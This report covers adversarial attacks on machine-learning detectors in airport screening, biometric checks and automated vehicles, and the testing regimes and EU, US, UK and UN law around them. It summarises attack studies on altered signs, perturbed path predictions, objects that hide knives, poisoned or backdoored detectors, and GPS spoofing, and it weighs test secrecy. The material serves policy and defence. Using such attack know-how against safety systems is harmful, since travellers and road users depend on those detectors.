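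In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv, alleging that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The agency cited a case in which a scanner at a school missed a knife that a student later used in a stabbing. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its products detect, and it allowed certain schools to cancel their contracts.

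No threshold lets a scanner catch every weapon without false alarms unless the scanner separates weapons from harmless objects perfectly. A recommendation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2023) sets out standards for metal detectors. The lowest, for places such as mass transit, explicitly accepts lower sensitivity in return for a fast flow of people and few unnecessary alarms. A transit agency that buys a detector on these terms knows that smaller weapons may get through. If it expected the detector to find everything, it might cut back on other precautions.

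### How much to publish

Security agencies have good reasons to keep test results secret. A smuggler could use a table of detection rates by item to choose what to bring, and an account of a successful covert test to learn how to get it through. Secrecy also stops manufacturers from tuning their products to the test. ECAC's laboratories discuss results with a manufacturer only orally, refer to the threats by code, and give no written details, even when a product passes.

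But secrecy also protects bad products and slow agencies. ECAC publishes only the products that pass, and a buyer can't tell from a pass whether a product barely met the standard or far exceeded it. In the 2025 case, the restrictions kept the finding from the officials who had to act on it. It helped that outsiders learned an unresolved finding existed, but publishing the details would have been the wrong remedy for secrecy within the government.

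GAO left detection rates and screening procedures out of the public version of its report but disclosed that none of the nine vulnerabilities had been resolved. NIST took a similar approach in its tests of face-matching attacks. An overall failure rate published after a delay gives an attacker little practical help, though it might encourage someone to try. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the methods and the results on particular items, and weakest for the number of open findings and how long they have been open.

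### What miles driven can prove

Developers of driverless cars can apply the 3/n rule to miles instead of bags. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which gives

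n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Waymo's fleet is now large enough to cover it much faster. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

However, even a perfect record over that distance is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because n is the number of attacks the cars have faced, not the number of miles they have driven. If a fleet drove 300 million miles, passed ten maliciously altered signs and responded correctly to all ten, an attack of that kind could still succeed up to 26 per cent of the time. If the fleet passed no altered signs, its record provides no evidence about such attacks.

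Past mileage is also a poor guide because attackers respond to what works. A successful attack may attract imitators, whereas a car skidding on ice does not make icy roads more common. Unlike most accidents, an attack can also spread through a fleet, since thousands of cars may run the same software. In the tests on commercial cars, each altered sign fooled a given model in every run or in none. A weakness that nobody has found in 300 million miles of driving could therefore affect many cars as soon as someone publishes it.

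A recent experiment shows that models can perform almost equally well in ordinary tests and still have serious weaknesses. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of path-predicting model on an Audi test car at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users, and predicted the car's path 20 steps ahead. Without an attack, all three had average errors below 0.08 metres.

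The team then changed each of the 97 numbers by at most 0.05. An attack calculated in one step increased the error at the end of the predicted path by 1.8 to 2.9 metres. One calculated in ten steps often increased it by more than 5 metres, and by nearly 8 in the worst case. The simplest network's error grew most under the stronger attack, but a more advanced design did only modestly better in some settings. The ordinary accuracy figures did not show how vulnerable the networks were to these attacks.

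These attacks would be hard to carry out on the road. The team assumed that an attacker had already bypassed the sensors and could write directly to the model's input. The limit of 0.05 could also allow large changes, because it applied to every number regardless of its unit. A change of 0.05 metres in another car's position is trivial, but if the model measures lane curvature per metre, the same change turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

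### Scenarios and simulation

Developers can use scenario tests to create dangerous situations rather than wait for them to occur by chance. For example, they might have a pedestrian step out from behind a parked van, then vary the details. Six details with ten values each give a million combinations. At 30 seconds per combination, a single car would need almost a year of non-stop driving to test them all, but 1,000 simulators running in parallel would finish in about eight hours.

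Such a grid works for speeds and distances, but not for attacks. A pattern of 100 by 100 black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions, far more than any computer could try. Testers have to search for a harmful pattern, as an attacker would, and a search that finds nothing may have been too weak.

They also have to decide how much of the driving system to include. The table compares the main options.

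| Kind of test | Real sensor data? | Can an error affect what the car meets next? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Yes | No | Lyu and colleagues' camouflaged car |
| Live on a car, with the model disconnected from the controls | Yes | No | Mohan and colleagues' path predictions |
| Closed-loop simulation | No | Yes | Sun and colleagues' diverted routes |
| Real car that drives itself on a closed site | Yes | Yes | Yahia and colleagues' mirror tests |

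Disconnecting the model from the controls let Mohan and colleagues test attacks on a moving car without risk. It also means that the 8-metre error was in the model's prediction and did not affect how the car moved. A car controlled by the model would make a new prediction many times a second, so it might correct itself, or each error might make the next one worse.

Closed-loop simulation can answer that question, and recent benchmarks rely on it. In 2026, Sun and colleagues diverted each of two driving models on 34 of 39 simulated routes. This puts the true success rate for similar routes in the same simulator between about 73 and 96 per cent. Running more routes would narrow the range, but it would not show whether the attack works outside the simulator. Simulation can overstate the danger because a simulated camera may lack the glare, blur and dirt that spoil a pattern on the road. It can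 also understate the danger because a real camera may have flaws that an attacker could exploit and that the simulated one lacks.

Researchers can check simulated attacks by repeating some of them physically and comparing the results. Liu and colleagues did this for baggage, and their real objects had about the same effect as the simulated ones. Vehicle researchers do it less often. Khan and colleagues found that most studies rely on stored data or simulation, and they recommend testing on closed tracks. They also recommend a halfway option called hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the vehicle's real computer processes simulated sensor signals. This would reveal problems such as a defence that runs too slowly on the car's computer, but not problems in the sensors themselves.

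### Hired attackers

A company can also pay a red team, a group of people who attack its system as a real opponent would. Unlike a fixed set of scenarios, a red team can change its approach when an attack fails. It can also combine methods, such as blocking one sensor and feeding false signals to another.

Independent researchers have done some of this work on vehicles. Ma and colleagues, for example, drove production cars past printed false signs. But outsiders rarely have a manufacturer's software, and university teams cannot test a robotaxi company's remote staff. A hired team could test both. No robotaxi company appears to have published how often hired attackers misled its complete system.

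Airport covert tests offer some lessons for such an exercise. The remote staff should not know when it will happen, or the company will measure only how they perform when they expect a test. Someone outside the team that built the software should track each finding until it is fixed. The attackers should then look for a way around the repair, because repeating the old attack shows only that the developers have blocked that one.

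### What an adversarial test has to state

Testing starts with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. Testing without access to the software shows what an outsider might achieve, but those results apply only until the software leaks or someone buys the product and takes it apart.

The testers also need to report their effort in terms that others can compare, such as hours, computing time and the number of attempts on the real system, because effort can greatly affect the results. Mohan and colleagues found that attacks calculated in ten steps did roughly three times the damage of those calculated in one. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each new design has a 2 per cent chance of working, an attacker who can try 100 in private has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

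Testers of a defence should report whether the attackers knew about it and redesigned their attack to get past it. They should also measure an outcome the operator cares about, such as whether a weapon gets past the checkpoint or a car fails to stop. Published tests usually cover only some of these points.

| Test | What the attackers knew and could reach | Reported effort | Redesigned to beat a defence? | Outcome measured |
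|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Adv with a real scanner | One research detector; objects placed in a bag | About a minute of computing per ten images | Not against every defence tried | Detector's score |
| US covert tests, 2015 | Not public | 70 attempts | Not public | Item gets through the checkpoint |
| Altered signs and commercial cars | Research detectors only; signs by the road | Six signs per function, three runs each | No | Sign missing from the car's display |
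| Path prediction on the Audi | The full model and its internal data | One or ten steps of calculation | No defence tested | Error in a path the car did not follow |

The covert tests measure the most useful outcome but reveal the least about the attackers, while the laboratory studies have the opposite weakness. A more complete report might describe three hypothetical teams that had the detector's software but not the operators' instructions. Each team worked for a month and redesigned its objects after every software update. Together they got a prohibited item past both the software and an operator who had not been warned in 12 of 60 attempts. That result would put the success rate of these particular objects between about 11 and 32 per cent, but three teams would be too few to show what another team might find.

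## Legal requirements for screening equipment

A government body has to approve a new detection algorithm before an airport can use it. That body's rules determine whether anyone checks how the algorithm responds to deception.

International law leaves rules for screening equipment to each country. Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, requires countries to screen passengers and cabin baggage, but ICAO does not approve scanners or their software. The annex also requires countries to ensure that critical aviation computer systems are protected against interference. That requirement does not mention objects designed to mislead a detector. ICAO's detailed security manual is restricted, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers such objects.

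### Approval in the European Union

Regulation 300/2008 contains the EU's common rules on aviation security, and the European Commission adds the details through implementing rules. One of these, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020), introduced an approval mark called the EU Stamp. Since October 2020, airports have been able to install most kinds of screening equipment only if it has the stamp or the stamp is pending.

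The Commission grants the stamp only to equipment that has been through ECAC's evaluation process. Airports can start using a product once it passes this laboratory evaluation, while the Commission's final approval is pending. A member state may set stricter requirements or run its own approval scheme if it notifies the Commission.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) brought software that detects prohibited items under these rules in April 2023. It also determines when the software can replace a person. A screener must view every image of cabin baggage from an ordinary X-ray machine. On an explosives detection system, the software can analyse the image instead, and a screener deals with any alarms.

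This limits the harm that objects like those in X-Adv could do on an ordinary X-ray machine, because a screener still looks at the bag. If a similar object worked on an explosives detection system that relies on the software, no screener would have to look. A knife would not normally set off the explosives detector, and the software would miss it. A partly classified decision sets additional rules for cabin baggage and may require further checks on bags that raise no alarm.

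The public requirement for the software is a single sentence: the software must detect prohibited items in baggage and indicate them with an alarm. The requirement does not mention adversarial attacks or any other attempt at deception.

The public rule for explosives detectors is more demanding. Detection must not depend on the shape, position or orientation of the explosive, and the machine must raise an alarm if it finds an item that prevents it from detecting explosives. The alarm requirement clearly covers shielding, but it may not cover an object that lies beside a threat and blocks nothing, as X-Adv's objects were meant to do.

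The detailed standards for both kinds of equipment are in the same partly classified decision, C(2015) 8005. National authorities share the classified parts with manufacturers that need them. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, the Commission kept a draft amendment to the decision out of its public register but gave it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The public therefore cannot find out whether the decision includes a test with adversarial objects.

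### When the software changes

Like ECAC's test results, EU approval applies only to a particular version of a product. Each entry in the EU's equipment database names the hardware version and the detection algorithm, and the equipment an airport installs must match the entry. Even a small change can lead to a new entry on ECAC's public list. One Leidos baggage scanner has entries from 2011 and 2013 with the same detection algorithm but different auxiliary software, and another from 2015 with a newer algorithm.

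Version control stops a manufacturer from changing a detector without anyone checking the result. It offers less protection against a backdoor, because a poisoned model can do well on ordinary test bags. It also slows down repairs. If a manufacturer retrains its detector to resist a newly published attack, airports have to keep using the vulnerable version until a laboratory has tested the new one.

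In the meantime, the Commission can suspend a stamp without notice. Airports may then keep using machines already installed, with compensatory measures where appropriate, such as more hand searches. If the Commission withdraws the stamp, airports must stop using the machines.

However, the Commission can take either step only if it has reason to believe the equipment does not meet the standard. If the standard does not cover adversarial objects, a detector easily fooled by one still complies. A member state could adopt stricter measures of its own, but other countries would not have to adopt them.

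### The United States

The TSA approves screening equipment and also runs most US checkpoints, so it is both the regulator and the main customer. Under section 44913 of title 49 of the US Code, the government can require the use of explosives detection equipment only after certifying that the equipment detects likely threats in realistic operating conditions. The section does not mention attacks on detection software.

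Aviation Security International (2012) describes a three-step qualification process that starts at the Transportation Security Laboratory and continues at the TSA's Systems Integration Facility. Products that pass go on a list from which the TSA can buy. A second list covers equipment that airports and airlines can buy and donate to the TSA. In March 2023, a CT scanner for cabin baggage was on both lists, according to its manufacturer, Smiths Detection (2023).

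Detection software can receive its own certification. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the TSA certified the same company's machine-learning software for prohibited items at "Level 2AB", which it describes as the agency's most rigorous explosives detection standard for checkpoints. This certification is not evidence of how often the software misses knives, with or without an object designed to hide them.

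No public TSA requirement appears to mention adversarial attacks. The agency treats most performance standards and test results as sensitive security information, a legal category of unclassified information that people with access are barred from disclosing to the public.

TSA's *Air Cargo Screening Technology List* (2021), a guide for companies that screen air cargo, names the devices that have passed a TSA-sponsored test, but the approved software versions appear only in the restricted edition. A researcher who found a weakness in one version could not tell from the public list whether cargo companies were allowed to run it. ECAC does publish software versions for the products it lists.

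The TSA does not include its own machines in the cargo list. It does not appear to have published its procedure for approving updates to them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new algorithm gets a full test or a shorter one.

### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the EU's aviation security rules in domestic law, and ministers took over the Commission's role. The Department for Transport sets the standards for screening equipment and decides what airports may use, and the Civil Aviation Authority checks that airports comply. The UK is still a member of ECAC, so the department can use results from the same laboratory tests as the EU.

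The legal basis is changing. A Department for Transport memorandum describes a draft UK instrument from 2026 that would revoke six pieces of inherited EU law, including all of Regulation 300/2008, what remains of the main implementing regulation, and a 2009 regulation that supplements the basic standards.

If these laws were revoked, ministers could still impose security measures on airports through directions under the Aviation Security Act 1982. But the requirements could become harder for outsiders to track, since parts of those directions are restricted. The UK's public rules do not appear to mention adversarial attacks or explain how the department approves a software update. The EU's AI Act, which does address such attacks, is not part of UK law.

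### How the AI Act reaches a baggage scanner

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest technical requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An object packed to hide a knife from a detector fits that description.

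*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of wrong outputs, and Article 15 of the Act covers both. The duty to cope with errors and faults applies if a detector misses a knife because the bag is unusually cluttered, while the duty to resist attacks applies if it misses the knife because a smuggler added an object to fool the detector. Article 15 does not set a required detection rate for either duty, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

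However, Article 15 does not apply directly to airport screening equipment. Regulation 300/2008 is in Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists product laws with their own approval systems. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products under those laws, and Article 15 is not one of them.

*Article 102* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, adds a sentence to Regulation 300/2008. When the Commission adopts detailed rules on the specifications, approval or use of security equipment that contains AI, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The added sentence covers any AI system in such equipment, so the Commission does not first have to decide whether a particular detector is high-risk.

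This duty falls on the Commission, not on manufacturers or airports, and it is fairly weak. The Commission could consider adversarial attacks and conclude that the existing standard is good enough. The duty also has no deadline, because it arises only when the Commission next adopts rules of this kind.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates on which parts of the Act apply:

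| Provision | Applies from | Effect on airport screening |
|---|---|---|
| Article 102 | 27 July 2026 | The Commission must consider the high-risk requirements in new equipment rules |
| High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Direct duties for some biometric and border systems |
| High-risk requirements for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | None for baggage detectors, which Section B exempts |

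Article 102 took effect six days before the original date of 2 August 2026, while the high-risk requirements were delayed by more than a year. The Commission had already amended its aviation security rules in February, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026). It described those amendments as minor, and they came too early for the new duty under Article 102 to apply.

The 2026 amendments treat machinery more strictly than screening equipment. They moved machinery into Section B too, but they require the Commission to write new safety rules for AI in machinery that reflect the Act's requirements, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. A similar deadline for screening equipment would have given manufacturers a date by which to prepare for adversarial tests.

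The amendments also make such tests easier to arrange. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a new Article 60a lets member states set up national schemes for testing high-risk AI in Section B products under real-world conditions. A country could use one to test how a checkpoint performs against objects designed to fool its software, but no country is obliged to.

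### Face matching and document checks

The AI Act can apply directly to biometric systems because Annex III lists some of their uses as high-risk. Whether it applies depends on the system's purpose, not on how easily someone could deceive it. The table draws on two sets of examples from the European Commission, *Biometrics* and *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

| Use | Treatment in the Commission's examples |
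|---|---|
| Confirming that a person is who they claim to be | Outside the high-risk biometric category |
| Recognising people who step up to a camera to enter a stadium | Outside it, because they take part actively |
| Identifying people from camera footage without their active involvement | High-risk |
| Live face recognition at a border crossing that gives officers identity matches | High-risk |
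| Checking a travel document for a morph | Outside the border-control category |
| Checking a document for a morph while assessing a visa application | High-risk |

An airline's boarding gate would probably not be high-risk, because passengers step up to the camera as they do at the stadium entrance. A border gate that compares a traveller's face only with the passport photograph is harder to classify. Confirming a claimed identity is outside the biometric category, but the gate does this for border control, and none of the examples quite matches it.

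The two entries for morphs show that the classification depends little on the attack. The same software could have to meet Article 15 in a visa office but not at the border, even though a missed morph could let the wrong person into the country in either place. The distinction is a poor guide to where deception would do the most harm. It makes more sense as protection for applicants, because a visa decision can seriously affect their rights.

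From December 2027, developers will have to address attacks on systems for the high-risk uses. A silicone mask is an input designed to make a face matcher fail, so the duty should cover presentation attacks as well as computer-generated patterns. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must generally comply by 2 August 2030.

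This exemption could discourage improvements. If retraining a face matcher to resist a new kind of mask counted as a significant change, the developer would have to meet all the high-risk requirements immediately, but could wait until 2030 if it left the weakness in place.

### Do secret standards protect travellers?

The best argument for keeping a detection standard secret is that it has to set a limit. EU explosives detectors must find "specified and higher" quantities of explosive, and an attacker who knew the specified quantity would know how much a machine is allowed to miss. Publishing a list of the objects used in an adversarial test would also help an attacker, who could start with objects that were not on it. Slow approval of updates makes disclosure more dangerous because weaknesses take longer to fix.

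Supporters of secrecy can also point out that the standards get some outside scrutiny. Manufacturers see the parts they need, national experts vote on EU implementing rules, and the European Parliament received the unpublished draft.

Critics can reply that secrecy works only if attackers have no other way to learn about the equipment. The researchers who examined the Rapiscan body scanner bought theirs on eBay, and the code for X-Adv is public. A smuggler can train a substitute detector without knowing the official standard. Independent researchers found most of the weaknesses described in the open literature, but they cannot tell whether the standard already covers each one, so they don't know which gaps to report.

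Secrecy also makes the AI Act hard to enforce in this field. Article 102 requires the Commission to take resistance to attack into account, but the standards that would show whether it has done so are partly classified. Passengers, airlines and journalists therefore could not tell whether the standards require a demanding adversarial test or none.

The two sides are mostly concerned with different information. Regulators can keep quantities and test objects secret and still disclose whether an adversarial test exists. Smugglers would learn little from knowing that there is one. Disclosing that there is no such test might encourage some of them, but it would also put pressure on regulators to add one.

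The EU already publicly requires explosives detectors to raise an alarm for items that prevent detection, but it keeps the details of the test secret. The Commission could add a similar rule requiring software that detects prohibited items to keep working when someone packs a bag to evade detection.

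## Legal requirements for automated vehicles, aircraft and ships

A baggage scanner has to pass a laboratory test before an airport can use it, but no fixed set of tests could cover everything an automated vehicle may meet on the road. Regulators therefore increasingly ask the developer to argue, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. How the rules divide safety from cybersecurity largely determines whether the developer must also deal with altered signs and false sensor signals.

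### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. With invented numbers, a robotaxi developer might include this example:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Altering a permanent stop sign in the service area does not create an unreasonable risk that the car will fail to stop |
| Argument | The car stops if either its camera or its stored map shows a stop sign, so an attacker who deceives only the camera fails |
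| Evidence | A survey found 99.8 per cent of the area's stop signs in the map. In 300 track runs with altered signs that were in the map, the car always stopped |
| Remaining doubt | The map lacks 0.2 per cent of the signs, and someone could shift the car's estimated position so that it looks up the wrong part of the map |

If an altered sign defeats the camera on 10 per cent of approaches and attackers pick signs at random, the car would fail to stop on one approach in 5,000 (0.002 × 0.1). But an attacker who picks a newly installed sign that the map lacks would succeed one time in ten. An assessor could accept all the evidence and still reject the claim, because the argument depends on gaps in the map being random. The developer could then narrow the claim to streets without recent roadworks, or make the car slow down at every junction.

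In a report for the UK's Department for Transport, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) recommended safety cases for low-speed automated vehicles. It advised against prescriptive rules because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard way to show that such vehicles were safe. Its proposed framework covers safety and security together.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it. If nobody at the company has thought of an attack, the safety case will contain no claim about it, so an assessor has to look for missing claims as well as check the existing ones.

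### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, they contain the same technical requirements but have different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it into its own law.

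UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States supported the rules, which were expected to enter into force in about a month. Regulation No. 185 is taking longer. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the text on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

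Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, describes four main duties for manufacturers:

- They must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and independent auditors check it periodically.
- They must test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
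- They must present a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- They must monitor vehicles in service, investigate and report safety problems, and use what they learn to update their analysis of hazards.

Vehicles must also record safety-related data. After a suspected attack, these records could help investigators find out what the software detected. Outsiders usually cannot find this out today.

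The rules rely on these duties more than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative told the forum in March. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, includes the meeting report. Fixed tests would be easier to enforce but also easier to prepare for.

Authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposed procedure for an apparent failure, in which the manufacturer repeats the authority's test and, if the result is similar, develops a remedy and gives the assessor evidence. If an altered sign caused the failure, the assessor should also ask for evidence that the remedy works against redesigned signs.

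### Do these rules cover deliberate deception?

The draft requires an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects, obey traffic rules and avoid causing collisions. These duties apply regardless of why the system fails. A competent driver stops at a stop sign with stickers on it and brakes for a pedestrian in a patterned shirt, so an automated car must do the same to meet the standard.

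The comparison with a human driver works well for adversarial attacks, because most of them mislead software but not people. The comparison is less helpful when a scene could deceive both, such as a wall painted to look like the road ahead.

However, the human benchmark is hard to measure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, objects that the draft does not define the benchmark or a way to show that a car meets it. An authority might also judge the car by its average performance, which can hide a serious weakness to one altered sign.

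Manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations in the safety case, but the alliance complains that the draft gives no guidance on how many situations are enough. Altered road signs would be difficult to call unforeseeable, since researchers have published attacks on them since 2017 and tested some on production cars. A manufacturer would have a better excuse for missing an entirely new kind of attack.

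Responsibility for collisions is also disputed. The alliance calls the ban on causing collisions unachievable because sensors can be obscured and other road users can behave unpredictably, and it would prefer a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could similarly argue that the person who altered a sign caused the crash, not the car. Under the alliance's test, an authority could ask whether the manufacturer had left out a reasonable safeguard, such as checking the map. That seems a better test for attacks, because no manufacturer can prevent every deception.

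A manufacturer also cannot avoid the problem by excluding attacks from the operational design domain, the conditions in which it intends the system to drive. It can exclude snow if the car detects snow and stops, but excluding altered signs would only help if the car could recognise the alteration.

Official guidance could settle some of these questions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the May draft covers normal driving, critical situations, failures, simulation, safety cases and monitoring. That summary does not list deliberate deception as a separate topic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, so it could not create a duty to run adversarial tests. But it could give altered signs as an example of a foreseeable situation that the safety case must address.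 The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Incident reporting rules also need clarification. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a control unit that affects safety. A printed sign that misleads the camera leaves the control unit intact, so a manufacturer might not report it as a cybersecurity threat. The incident could still count as a safety problem, but the alliance says the draft's reporting thresholds include medical attention and a vehicle being towed. A car that drives through an empty junction because of such a sign, without hitting anything, would meet neither of these thresholds.

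### What UN Regulation No. 155 covers

The EU has applied a separate cybersecurity regulation to all new cars since July 2024. This regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires a manufacturer to have a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect against them and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, concentrating on high risks.

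The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, describes this regulation as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Agency staff assess the manufacturer's management system and interview the people involved. After approval, the manufacturer must watch for new attacks and report to the agency at least once a year.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer left any of them out of its risk assessment. The table compares this list with attacks that researchers have tested.

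| Attack | Nearest entry in the annex | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | Impersonated messages, with satellite navigation as an example | Yes |
| False braking warning from another car | Malicious messages between vehicles | Yes |
| Backdoor in a supplier's model | Software engineered to enable an attack | Yes |
| False lidar or radar signals | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Probably |
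| Mirror placed by the road | None that clearly fits | Doubtful |
| Altered stop sign | None that clearly fits | Doubtful |

Covering a threat in law does not guarantee an effective defence. Against false satellite signals, the annex requires the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, but ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no digital signature to check. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered signed navigation data since July 2025, though a spoofer can still record genuine signals and replay them with a delay. For some kinds of data manipulation, the annex suggests comparing several sources. As with sensor fusion, this fails if the attacker alters the sources so that they agree.

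### Does a printed sign count as a cyberattack?

UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". On a narrow reading, an altered stop sign is not such a threat, because the camera records it correctly and every component works as designed. The person who puts up the sign also does not break into a computer, send a signal or touch the car.

The regulation can also be read more broadly. It defines a threat as anything that could cause an unwanted incident and lead to harm, and manufacturers must consider "any other relevant risk" besides those in the annex. One example in the annex is using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor. Like the altered sign, the magnet changes what the sensor measures without anyone breaking into the software.

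However, the magnet acts on part of the vehicle, while the sign stands on a public road. The annex's remedy for physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which makes no sense for a sign that anyone may look at. The narrow reading therefore fits the regulation better, although an authority could argue for the broader one.

General safety rules are better suited to the altered sign, because the developer has to correct the misreading whether an attacker or a vandal applied the stickers. But safety engineers who think only about accidents may test only a few common kinds of graffiti. They need to assume, as the security team does, that someone will search for the worst case. Each team may also leave the problem to the other, so an authority should ask who is responsible for it and which claim in the safety case covers it.

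The UK Department for Transport's *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025* (2022) lists a recommendation that a regulator should be able to use its safety powers whenever poor security creates a safety concern. The regulator could then act without first deciding whether a misleading sign is a cyberattack.

The law can also punish attackers. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with traffic equipment, including signs, when it would be obvious to a reasonable person that doing so is dangerous. This may deter pranksters, but it does not protect a pedestrian whom an automated car has failed to detect.

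### How the technical standards divide the problem

Engineers mostly work from technical standards, which are more detailed than the regulations but voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Different standards cover different parts of the altered-sign problem.

| Standard | Main subject | Application to an altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electronics and software | Little, because nothing has broken |
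| ISO 21448 | Dangers that arise when nothing has broken, for example because software misreads an unusual scene | Fits accidental damage or graffiti, but excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of a vehicle's electronic systems | Applies if the manufacturer treats the sign as an attack on the camera system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | Applies to the model's error and the training data behind it |
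| UL 4600 | Contents of a safety case for an autonomous product | The safety case should address the danger and point to evidence |

ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 call for different ways of estimating risk. Engineers using ISO 21448 look for conditions that trigger a wrong response and consider how often a vehicle will meet them. This works for graffiti that fools the software by accident. If one stop sign in 100,000 has such graffiti and a fleet passes a million stop signs a day, the fleet will misread about ten signs a day. If an attacker then copies the graffiti onto a sign at a junction that 500 of the fleet's cars pass each day, the total rises to about 510, which engineers could not have predicted from the count of accidental cases.

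Engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 instead consider how feasible an attack is. They can rate the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge it requires, and the attacker's opportunity to carry it out. These ratings can change quickly. Bill Swearingen needed millions of trials to design his car wrap, but anyone with the finished design would need only a printer. A manufacturer therefore has to update its risk assessment when someone publishes an attack, as Regulation No. 155 requires for the threats it covers.

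That regulation names ISO 26262, an earlier version of ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of standards that an approval authority's cybersecurity staff should know. Its drafters evidently expected those staff to consider safety as well. A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems, and BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists data security among its subjects. A manufacturer could use these standards together by keeping one list of ways to mislead the vehicle and assigning each one to a named team.

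### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. Federal law requires those standards to be objective, and none yet specifies how well an automated driving system must perform. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has studied how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs, including automated ones, according to its *Technical Translation Research* (2025).

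The new global regulation does not change this automatically. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in the underlying agreement are expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons in writing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own rules, but expects it to influence regulators and companies.

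NHTSA's main power over cars vulnerable to adversarial attack is to order a recall after sale. It can do so if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, whether engineers would call it a safety problem or a security problem. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took remote control of a Jeep. A car that always misreads a certain altered sign could in principle meet the test for a recall, though the manufacturer might argue that the fault lies with whoever altered the sign.

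A recall depends on someone discovering the defect. NHTSA collects reports of incidents involving automated vehicles, but in 2026 it asked for approval to continue with streamlined requirements that focus on critical safety information. Fewer forms may leave staff more time for serious cases, but may also make it harder to notice a series of minor errors at the same junction.

States fill part of the gap by deciding who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used this power to bar Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework, according to Sidley.

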